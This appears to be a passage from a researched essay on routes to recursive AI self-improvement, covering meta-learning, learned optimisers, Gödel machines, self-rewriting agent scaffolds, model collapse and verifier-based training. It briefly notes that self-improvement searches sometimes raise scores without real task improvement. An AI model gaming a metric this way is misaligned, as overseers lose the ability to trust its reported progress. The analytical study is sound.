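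Some evidence also supports LeCun's approach. In 2025, his then-colleagues at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, followed by less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The trained model could plan simple robot-arm movements, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is a promising result on a narrow range of tasks.

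The leading AI systems of 2026 make his claim harder to test because they are no longer the pure text predictors he described. They also learn from images, use software tools, and undergo extensive reinforcement learning. If they reach human-level ability, he could attribute it to something other than scaling up text prediction. Either way, he does not think people need to write a theory of human cognition first. The kind of world model he proposes is a learning system, and he disagrees with the makers of language models mainly about what such a system should learn from and predict.

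### An undiscovered algorithm in the cortex

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who now studies how the brain works, makes a different proposal in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple, still undiscovered learning algorithm that is much more powerful than the methods behind language models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*, Liron and Byrnes (2025) discuss his view that language models will plateau.

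Part of the case is that the cortex looks much the same all over, though it handles vision, language and planning. In people blind from an early age, areas that normally process sight can help with reading Braille. People also do things that evolution cannot have prepared them for, such as designing rockets, so whatever the cortex does must be very general.

If Byrnes is right, researchers could learn a great deal from the brain without a full theory of it. They would need to find only the algorithm by which the cortex learns, and could leave the rest to training, as with Turing's child machine. That one piece of neuroscience would be extremely valuable, and most of Allen and Greaves's complexity brake would no longer apply.

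One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in profitable technologies, but replies that they do happen and gives wheeled suitcases as one example. Wheels and suitcases were both well understood, however, and suitcase makers were not spending hundreds of billions of dollars on finding something better.

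The cortex's uniform appearance also does not show that its algorithm is simple. The cortex works closely with other parts of the brain, and its areas differ in the kinds of cells they contain and how these connect. Byrnes's proposal is a plausible account of one possible route to the first step. But AI has to take that route only if he is also right that language models and their successors will stop improving too soon, and so far they have kept improving.

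### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet designed a test that bears on several of these claims. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. By this definition, a program that plays chess very well after millions of practice games may not be very intelligent.

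Chollet drew on psychologists' theory that infants are born with some basic knowledge about the world. In this theory, infants expect objects to hold together and to persist when hidden, expect agents to pursue goals, and have some sense of number and simple geometry. He designed ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI, so that solving its tasks would require this knowledge and as little else as possible.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to fill every enclosed space with yellow. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers helps little. Chollet expected larger deep-learning systems, trained in the usual way, to fail.

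For several years he was right. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024, despite being trained with far more compute. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with much more compute per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3, a language model, with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and had also trained it on some of the published puzzles. Chollet accepted o3 as a real advance. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified scores of about 98% for the best models.

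The foundation released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to explore to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model at launch scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

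Chollet was therefore right that training larger models to predict text would not be enough. But the systems that did better were still learning systems, and their developers are not known to have built in the innate knowledge he listed. Either the models learned something equivalent from their data, or they found another way to solve the puzzles. These results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines cannot handle material they have not seen, since the foundation does not publish the games used for scoring. The evidence is limited, because each game has fixed rules and is much tidier than the open-ended situations Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

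The scores are less informative about intelligence as Chollet defines it, because they don't account for how much experience a model had before the test. A developer can train a model on the published games or on thousands of similar ones. A person who solves a new game after ten minutes has learned from years or decades of ordinary life. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice Astra had at anything similar.

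The software around the model also has a large effect on its score. To play a game, a model needs a program called a harness, which shows it the screen, passes on its actions, and controls how much of the game so far it can still see. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

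The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. But the higher figure is relevant to what AI can do in practice, because companies use models with such software. It also suggests that part of what looked like an inability to learn during a game was difficulty keeping track of a long game. OpenAI's engineers removed most of that difficulty without a theory of human memory. A system that improved itself would have to find changes like this on its own.

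## How can a system learn to learn better?

Engineers often improve an AI system by changing how it learns. Meta-learning automates part of that work. A program adjusts a learning procedure, measures how well a learner does with it, and adjusts it again. Researchers have used meta-learning to find better starting points, better training rules and whole algorithms. An intelligence explosion would also require whatever makes these improvements to get better at making them.

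### Learning by gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The loss *L* measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which changing the parameters θ would raise the loss fastest, so each training step moves them a little the opposite way:

new θ = θ − η∇*L*(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 10, and a loss of θ². The gradient is 2θ, or 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves θ from 10 to 8, and the loss falls from 100 to 64. On a second task with a loss of 3θ², the gradient at 10 is 60, so one step with the same learning rate moves θ to 4, and the loss falls from 300 to 48.

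People usually choose the learning rate. Training is slow if the rate is too small, and a step overshoots the minimum if it is too large. At a rate of 0.4, the second task's parameter would jump from 10 to −14 and its loss would rise to 588.

### Two nested loops

Meta-learning puts an outer loop around this inner one. The inner loop trains a learner on a task. The outer loop then changes something about the learner, such as its learning rate, to lower the loss that remains after inner training. If φ stands for whatever the outer loop can change, it looks for the φ that minimises

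*J*(φ) = average over tasks of *L*(θ after inner training with φ).

One variant of this formula, used in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), adds up the loss at every inner step, which also rewards a learner for improving quickly.

In the two-task example, let φ be the learning rate and let the inner loop take one step from θ = 10:

| Learning rate | Loss on first task | Loss on second task | Average |
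|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 | 48 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 192 | 104 |

The outer loop can use gradient descent as well. At a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the learning rate is −880. If the outer loop has a learning rate of its own, say 0.0001, its first step gives

0.1 + 0.0001 × 880 = 0.188.

The average loss is then 21.9, close to the best possible value of 21.4. But someone had to choose the outer loop's rate of 0.0001. With a rate of 0.001, the inner learning rate would have jumped to 0.98 and the average loss to about 3,600. A third loop could tune the outer loop's rate, but it would need settings too.

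### Learned starting points

In 2017, Chelsea Finn and colleagues published model-agnostic meta-learning, which learns where the inner loop should start. Suppose the best value of θ is 2 for one task and 8 for another, and that inner training halves the distance to that value. Starting from 0 leaves gaps of 1 and 4. Starting from 5 leaves a gap of 1.5 on each task, which reduces the total squared error from 17 to 4.5.

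Finn and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of object that the network had not seen before. After one labelled photograph of each kind, it classified about 49% of new photographs correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues later found that accuracy stayed about the same if only the network's last layer learned in the inner loop. The outer loop had mostly found features useful for all the tasks, so the network had better prior knowledge rather than a better way of learning.

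### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Adam, one of the most widely used, adjusts each parameter's step using running averages of its recent gradients and their squares. People designed Adam, but a small neural network can also act as an optimiser, taking in similar information and outputting the parameter changes. The outer loop trains this small network to train other networks.

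In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a learned optimiser on a wide range of tasks. On more than 14% of their test tasks, it was over 16 times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. But according to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), the user has to tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will take. Training VeLO itself took 4,000 TPU months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), roughly ten times the compute for GPT-3, and the optimiser still did not work well on models with more than 600 million parameters.

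Those last comparisons come from *Celo2*, in which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a much simpler optimiser in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, using tasks that involved classifying images of 8 by 8 pixels. The optimiser then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks it had learned on, and did at least as well as a well-tuned version of Adam. Part of the improvement came from giving the optimiser less to learn by leaving the step size to people. An earlier version, which also learned how the step size should change during training, failed on large models.

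Huang and colleagues first had their optimiser imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually let it follow its own updates. It beat Adam and Muon, a newer hand-designed rule, on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion. The outer loop, which trained the optimiser itself, also used a version of Adam.

A learned optimiser could also replace Adam in training learned optimisers. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reports that a learned optimiser trained new learned optimisers from scratch. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021) describes a process that used no hand-designed optimisers. A group of randomly initialised optimisers trained themselves, slowly at first and then much faster, because each improvement made them better at producing the next.

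This is a small but real case of recursive self-improvement. It does not show that the process could continue indefinitely. A better optimiser gets a network to a low loss sooner, but it cannot invent a new kind of network or decide what the network should learn. The researchers also used a fixed procedure to select the better self-training optimisers and vary them.

### Searching for whole algorithms

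Automated machine learning, or AutoML, can search a much larger space. Early projects mostly looked for good ways to combine network layers that experts had designed. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang et al., 2020) instead started from empty programs, each with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The search could fill these parts with 65 operations from school-level mathematics. The researchers excluded derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

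The search worked by evolution. It repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best one, made a random change to the copy, and discarded the oldest program in the population. Each processor core tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second.

Even on a simplified version of the search, with data that a straight-line formula could fit, only about one random program in 10 million was good enough. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. In one experiment it rediscovered backpropagation, although Real and colleagues had limited it to the operations a small neural network needs.

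They then removed that restriction and used real images. The best program told pairs of image categories apart with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network. It used several known techniques that the search had rediscovered, including adding noise to the input and rescaling the gradient. The search also adapted to the amount of training data. When there were only 80 examples, 8 of 30 searches added noise inside the model, which helps prevent it from memorising the examples. None of the 30 searches with 800 examples did so.

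The hand-designed network was a weak baseline by 2020 standards. The evolved programs had no loops and handled one example at a time, so they could not express convolution or some other techniques used in the best networks. Researchers also had to edit evolved programs by hand to make them work on new tasks. The search found good algorithms but could not expand the space of programs its designers had given it.

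Language models can propose more sensible changes than random mutation does. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms. On 17 simulated control tasks, the median gain was about 40% over the researchers' own version of a standard algorithm. Some of the largest gains are the least reliable. On a pushing task, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, but the standard deviation was 1,875, so the new algorithm probably still failed in some runs.

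### Learning from a prompt

Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, although nobody designed an outer loop to teach them how. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-3 answered 34% of three-digit additions correctly without examples and 80% when the prompt included solved examples, with no change to its parameters.

Brown and colleagues described this as meta-learning, with ordinary training as the outer loop and reading the prompt as the inner loop. Text is full of lists, tables and repeated patterns in which earlier items help predict later ones. A network that can learn from what it has just read therefore predicts better, so training favours that ability. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found one simple mechanism for it, in which some parts of a network look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict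 whatever followed it last time.

A model does not always learn something new from the examples in its prompt. Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on many tasks fell only slightly. The examples seem to have mainly shown the model which familiar task it faced. But Shivam Garg and colleagues trained networks to predict the values of random linear functions from examples. These networks did almost as well as the standard statistical method on functions they had never seen, so they cannot have been recalling the answers.

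A model's ability to learn from a prompt is good evidence that an ability to learn can arise as a by-product of training on something else. This ability does not compound by itself, because what the model learns from the prompt does not change the training procedure that produced the ability.

### A reinforcement-learning rule found by machine

In most reinforcement-learning algorithms, people write the rules for what an agent predicts, usually its future reward, and for how it corrects its predictions and chooses its actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes an early example of a program learning such a rule itself. The program learned the rule in very simple environments, and agents trained with it could then make progress on Atari games.

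Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, did this on a far larger scale and published the results in *Nature*. They replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network, the meta-network, which reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and gives it targets to learn from. The search for a better rule went as follows:

1. Give the meta-network random parameters, so that at first it teaches the agents nothing useful.
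2. Let many agents learn at once, each in its own game, using targets from the same meta-network.
3. Measure how well the agents play, and trace the result back through their updates to find out which change to the meta-network would have helped them more.
4. Make that change and repeat.

The agents' predictions had no meaning fixed in advance. Some came to forecast large rewards, and others came to forecast how undecided the agent would be about its later actions.

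Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari games to find the first rule, Disco57. The *Nature* article reports that new agents trained with the rule scored 13.86 on those games, where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a human tester. This score, an average over the middle half of the results, was higher than any earlier rule had achieved, including MuZero's. Games that the search had not used are a fairer test, so the researchers tried Disco57 on two collections of them. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on three further games. Across these benchmarks, the rules either beat the best existing algorithms or were competitive with them. The rules also improved as the researchers used more varied games to find them.

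Two small independent studies suggest some caution. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, the DeepMind algorithm from the 2010s that learned Atari games by replaying old experience. Luo reversed the controls partway through a simple catching game. Disco103 led by 0.52 on a measure of recovery, but trailed by 0.09 when both algorithms stored the same amount of past experience. DQN's larger store had apparently hurt its recovery because it contained examples from before the change.

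In the other study, *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained agents on six standard tasks. Disco103 beat DQN on two of them and lost on four. These results are weak evidence about the published scores, because Gaspard used small networks that read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and trained them for a much shorter time.

Disco103 does not improve itself. Its parameters stay fixed once the search ends, and the agents it trains learn to play games, not to design learning rules. People wrote the search procedure, which ran on 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours.

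### The Gödel machine

In principle, a program could improve every part of itself, including the part that makes the improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a program, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The program works on its ordinary task while searching for proofs about its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over its lifetime.

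The machine looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search.

When the machine finds a proof that a change to its own code is worthwhile, it makes the change. The rewrite may replace the method it uses for its ordinary task, the proof searcher, or both. Suppose the proof searcher discovers a way to run one of its own subroutines twice as fast. If the change takes a second to install and the machine will run for years, it may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the exact expected utility of either making the change or not making it.

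Schmidhuber proved that any such change is globally optimal in a particular sense. The alternative to making the change is to keep searching, which includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting for one of those were worth more, the inequality would be false, and a machine with consistent axioms could not have proved it. The comparison also accounts for how a change would affect all later changes, so the machine doesn't need a separate level to improve the improver. It can change its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one.

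The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may be unable to prove that some rewrites are improvements. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related problem. Such a system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine cannot approve a successor just by trusting its proofs unless the successor uses weaker axioms.

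Even when a proof exists, finding it can take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-finding program a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With ten possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine might speed up its search later, but it first has to find a proof that lets it do so.

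The axioms are probably a bigger obstacle. Schmidhuber says they can include probabilities, so the machine does not need certainty about the world. But someone still has to supply a mathematical description from which useful conclusions follow. Nobody has a description of human language or of software users that would let a machine prove that a new network design will earn more reward, so engineers find out by training and testing the network.

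Schmidhuber also argues that if no proof of an improvement exists, people cannot do much either. This seems wrong in practice, because most advances in deep learning came from experiments, without proof that they would work. A self-improving system could also use experiments, like the language-model agents that rewrite their own code. But it would then lose the theorem's guarantee, and a change that passed its current tests might make later improvements harder.

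### What people still decide

None of these methods contains a theory of human cognition. Language models learn from human writing, and the networks have some features inspired by neuroscience, but the outer loops measure only whether learning improves. Meta-learning therefore doesn't support Allen and Greaves's claim that someone must first understand how people think. However, people still make many of the most important decisions.

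| Method | What the program can change | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Learned starting points | Initial parameters | Tasks, network design and training rule |
| Learned optimisers | The rule for updating parameters | Tasks, loss and the inputs to the rule |
| AutoML-Zero | The whole learning algorithm | Tasks, permitted operations and the evolutionary procedure |
| Learning from a prompt | Its behaviour for the rest of that prompt | Training text, network design and prediction objective |
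| Disco57 and Disco103 | The reinforcement-learning rule, during the search | Games, rewards and the procedure for improving the rule |
| Gödel machine | Potentially all its software | Initial axioms and utility function |

The outermost objective might not have to change. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it still produced animals that can do mathematics. A fixed objective is more of a problem if a system can satisfy it too easily. For instance, once an agent plays all its training games perfectly, better learning no longer earns a higher score.

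A system could avoid this by creating new tasks for itself. Gaspard tested a simple version of this idea by using random neural networks as games. A learning rule trained on 16 of them did better than its untrained version on all 26 games in the study, including the six standard tasks, but it did worse than DQN on all six. Gaspard also designed the family of random networks and used a version of DQN to select games that were worth learning. To do this job entirely by itself, a system would have to recognise which new tasks would teach it something useful.

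The search space would also have to grow. AutoML-Zero could not discover a method that needed loops, because its programming language had none. A system that writes programs in an ordinary language doesn't have this restriction, but its search space is so large that random changes are very unlikely to find a better method. The system needs a way to choose which changes to try, and that way of choosing would also have to improve.

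Each extra level also multiplies the computation required. If an inner training run takes an hour and the outer loop needs 1,000 of them, the search takes about six weeks on one machine. A third loop that needed 1,000 such searches would take 114 years. More machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the computation. Training on tiny tasks, as Moudgil and colleagues did, takes much less computation, but it works only if the results carry over to large ones.

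AI researchers now act as the top level. They notice that a search has stopped making progress, work out why, and change the tasks, the search space or the measure of success. If an AI system could do this well, the top level could improve along with the rest. The system probably would not need a theory of human cognition, since the researchers who do this work now don't have one.

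## What happened when AI systems were set to improve themselves?

Since 2023, researchers have given language models some of the work that people do at the top level of meta-learning. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe three ways AI could repeatedly improve AI. It could write better code and designs for the next system, produce better data for that system to learn from, or divide the work among many agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks.

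Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compare these routes to genetic evolution, culture and the division of labour. Einstein, for example, needed a human brain, centuries of earlier physics and other people to grow his food. Human genes change slowly, so most recent human progress came from culture and cooperation. AI systems can change their code quickly and precisely, so the first route may matter more for them than for humans.

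### Programs that rewrite the code around a model

Developers surround a language model with ordinary code, called a scaffold, to make it do long jobs. The scaffold sets the model's prompts, runs the programs the model writes and selects among its answers. Since a scaffold is a program, a model can try to improve it.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a scaffold that prompted a model for several improved versions of a program and kept the best. They then repeatedly applied the scaffold to its own code. They scored each new scaffold by how well it improved programs for the separate task of working out which of ten binary digits determine a label when some labels are wrong.

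With GPT-4, the average score rose over one to three rounds. GPT-4 proposed several search strategies, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and building on them. With GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes suggested making random changes to lines of code, which did little harm to a short program but broke the longer scaffold, and the damaged scaffold was then used for the next round.

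One scaffold that GPT-4 had improved also worked better than the original on five new tasks. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. Zelikman and colleagues did not think the improved scaffolds were better than ones designed by experts, and they pointed out that the model itself never changed. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 suggests that a system needs a certain level of ability before rewriting itself does more good than harm.

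The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses tests in place of the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it keeps an archive of coding agents and explores several lines of descent at once. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, has it edit its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. An agent that scores poorly can stay in the archive because a later change may improve it.

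After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks in Polyglot, a programming test, up from 14.2% at the start. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20% to 50%. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to write several solutions and compare them. The language model stayed fixed. The step that determined what each agent should improve also stayed fixed, and people had designed it for coding.

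An agent's score may not predict how good its descendants will be, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor, judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. This selects for the ability to produce better agents, which is closer to what an intelligence explosion requires.

### Improving the part that makes improvements

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself. This need not be true of other skills, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry may be no better at editing its own code.

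In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limitation. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another part rewrites the program, including itself. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine. But their rewriting step was not designed for coding, so the researchers could use hyperagents for other work without adapting that step by hand.

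One such task was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. After 100 rounds, the median score on unseen papers had risen from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewing program. The rise is less dramatic than it looks because the first agent scored zero for not answering in the required format, and tossing a coin would have scored about 50%.

The other task was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 for a standard reward function. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to both tasks scored 59% on the paper task and 0.348 on the robot task. Hyperagents scored higher on both, but the differences were not statistically significant.

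Jenny Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting part had improved. When they kept it fixed at its original version, the median score stayed at 0 on papers and reached only 0.213 on robots. They then took rewriting parts that had developed on papers and robots and used them to write programs that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, these rewriting parts produced much better graders, while the original usually produced no improvement. The developed versions had acquired useful methods, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance.

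This is some of the best evidence so far that an AI system can get better at improving AI systems. Part of the gain may again have come from learning to answer in the right format, since the first grader had also scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. The language model, the tasks and the scoring never changed, and in the main experiments neither did the method for choosing which agents to develop further. The researchers say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

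### Improving how models are trained

A better scaffold gets more out of the model inside it but doesn't change the model itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) also improved the process that trains such models. People give it a program and an automatic way to score new versions. Gemini models propose changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each version, and the best ones go into a database that Gemini draws on in the next round.

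AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969. DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered recovers 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.

AlphaEvolve's most important result here was a better way to break up a large matrix calculation used in training Gemini itself. The calculation ran 23% faster, but total training time fell by only 1% because the calculation took up about a twentieth of that time.

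Gemini had therefore helped make Gemini's training more efficient, which is a feedback loop of the kind Good imagined. But a 1% saving only lets a company do about 101 training runs for the price of 100. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said each cycle takes months. People also chose which programs to improve and how to score them.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a much faster loop in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent relied on a much more capable model than the one it was training, and the experiment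 left that model unchanged, so the discoveries did not make the agent better at finding further improvements.

| System | What could change | What stayed fixed | Gain | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The scaffold | The model, task and scoring | Better with GPT-4, worse with GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 improved over 1–3 rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The model, tests and the step that gives instructions | Polyglot: 14.2% to 30.7% | 80 rounds |
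| Hyperagents | The code for the task and for rewriting | The model, tasks, scoring and choice of parents | Paper review: 0% to 71% | 100 rounds |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people supply, including training code | The scoring | 1% less training time for Gemini | Months for each trip round the loop |
| Karpathy's loop | Training code for a small model | The agent, data and scoring | 11% less training time | About 700 trials |

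It is hard to say where most of these gains would level off. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents ran for a number of rounds fixed in advance, so the end of a run does not show that improvement had stopped. Such searches also sometimes raise a system's score without making it any better at the task.

### Can a model learn from its own writing?

Genewein and colleagues' second route is through data, with a language model generating text to train its successor. A model can produce as much text as its owner will pay for, but Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, explains why this training can't continue to work without limit if the successor simply learns to predict the text.

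Let *Q* be the probabilities that the old model gives to different pieces of text, and *R* those of the new one. The new model's average loss on the old model's text is

entropy of *Q* + mismatch between *Q* and *R*.

The entropy measures how unpredictable the old model's writing is, and training the new model does not change it. The mismatch is never negative, and it is zero only when *R* equals *Q*. Perfect training therefore produces an exact copy. If the old model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 30% of the time, a perfectly trained new model does too.

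Real training is worse than this because it uses a limited sample. Suppose each generation learns from 100 pieces of text. Something that appears in 1% of the old model's writing has a 37% chance of being missing from the sample, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If the next model learns only from that sample, it has no way to recover what was lost. Zenil measures diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. In a simple model where each generation exactly copies the frequencies in its sample, this falls on average by a factor of

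1 − 1/*N*

per generation, where *N* is the size of the sample. With 100 examples, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations. Larger samples slow the loss but do not stop it.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect, which they called model collapse, in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in every generation.

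Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that collapse depends on throwing old data away. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If every dataset is kept, the *i*-th one makes up only 1/*i* of the total and adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The total error can then never exceed

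1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error. After 100 generations, replacing the data would have multiplied the error by 100. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models and image models.

Keeping the original data therefore prevents runaway decline, but it does not make a model better. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. The two findings are compatible because an error can stay within limits without shrinking.

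### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model solves a kind of mathematics problem on 10% of its attempts. If it trains on all of them, it will still solve 10%. If it trains only on the attempts that a proof checker accepts, it should solve more next time. The model wrote every example, but the checker added information about which ones are right. At a 10% success rate, each verdict adds about half a bit of information on average. In self-play, the rules of Go add information in the same way, by determining who won.

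Zenil compared loops with and without such a check. In each of 48 small artificial worlds, the system had to work out a hidden rule and predict what came next. After 14 rounds, a loop that trained on its own predictions was right 54% of the time. A loop that could check randomly chosen predictions against the world was right 99% of the time, and one that chose which predictions to check was right every time. All three fit all the evidence they had accepted, so the first loop had no internal sign of its errors.

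A model can also write the problems. In Absolute Zero (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues used one language model in two roles. As the proposer, it wrote short computer programs and turned them into puzzles. As the solver, it had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. The researchers checked the answers by running the code.

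The proposer earned a reward only for puzzles that the solver got right on some attempts but not all, and harder ones earned more. A puzzle solved on one attempt in eight earned ⅞, while one that was never solved earned nothing. This encouraged the proposer to write puzzles at the edge of the solver's ability, so the difficulty could rise as the solver improved.

The loop began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. A model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it trained only on programming puzzles. Its programming score rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. People supplied no problems for this stage, which is what "Zero" refers to, but the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

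Another 2025 system, R-Zero, also wrote its own problems, but it had no reliable verifier, so it treated the solver's most common answer as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of those answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. A system like this trains on a growing share of wrong answers, although its scores may rise at first.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

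Researchers dispute what models gain from this kind of training. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after training, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models often overtook them when each had hundreds.

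Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving problem A and a 1% chance of solving problem B. Training raises its chance on A to 60% but lowers its chance on B to zero. With one attempt at each, the trained model does far better. With 256 attempts at each, the original model has a 99% chance of solving A and a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

Researchers at Nvidia found contrary evidence in the same year when they trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. Another group pointed out that an original model can reach the right answer in mathematics by bad reasoning, so giving it hundreds of attempts may overstate its ability. Yue and colleagues' result therefore seems to reflect the limits of some training methods rather than of reinforcement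 learning in general.

The difference may also matter less than it first appears. If a task has five steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model will complete the task about a third of the time. It could already do each step occasionally, but for practical purposes it has gained a new ability. It can then learn from its successes on the whole task, which it could hardly have done before.

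These experiments used models far smaller than today's best. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI in 2026, many with machine-checked proofs. The model might have produced these proofs before reinforcement learning if given enough attempts, but nobody could run enough attempts to find out.

### Many agents working together

The third route, division of labour, has the least evidence. If specialised agents do a job with less computation, the saved computation could run more agents and allow further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues think today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, since the "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions. They are unsure whether this route will play a major or a minor part.

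Adding agents does not always help. In late 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. A group with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. But every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depends on the one before.

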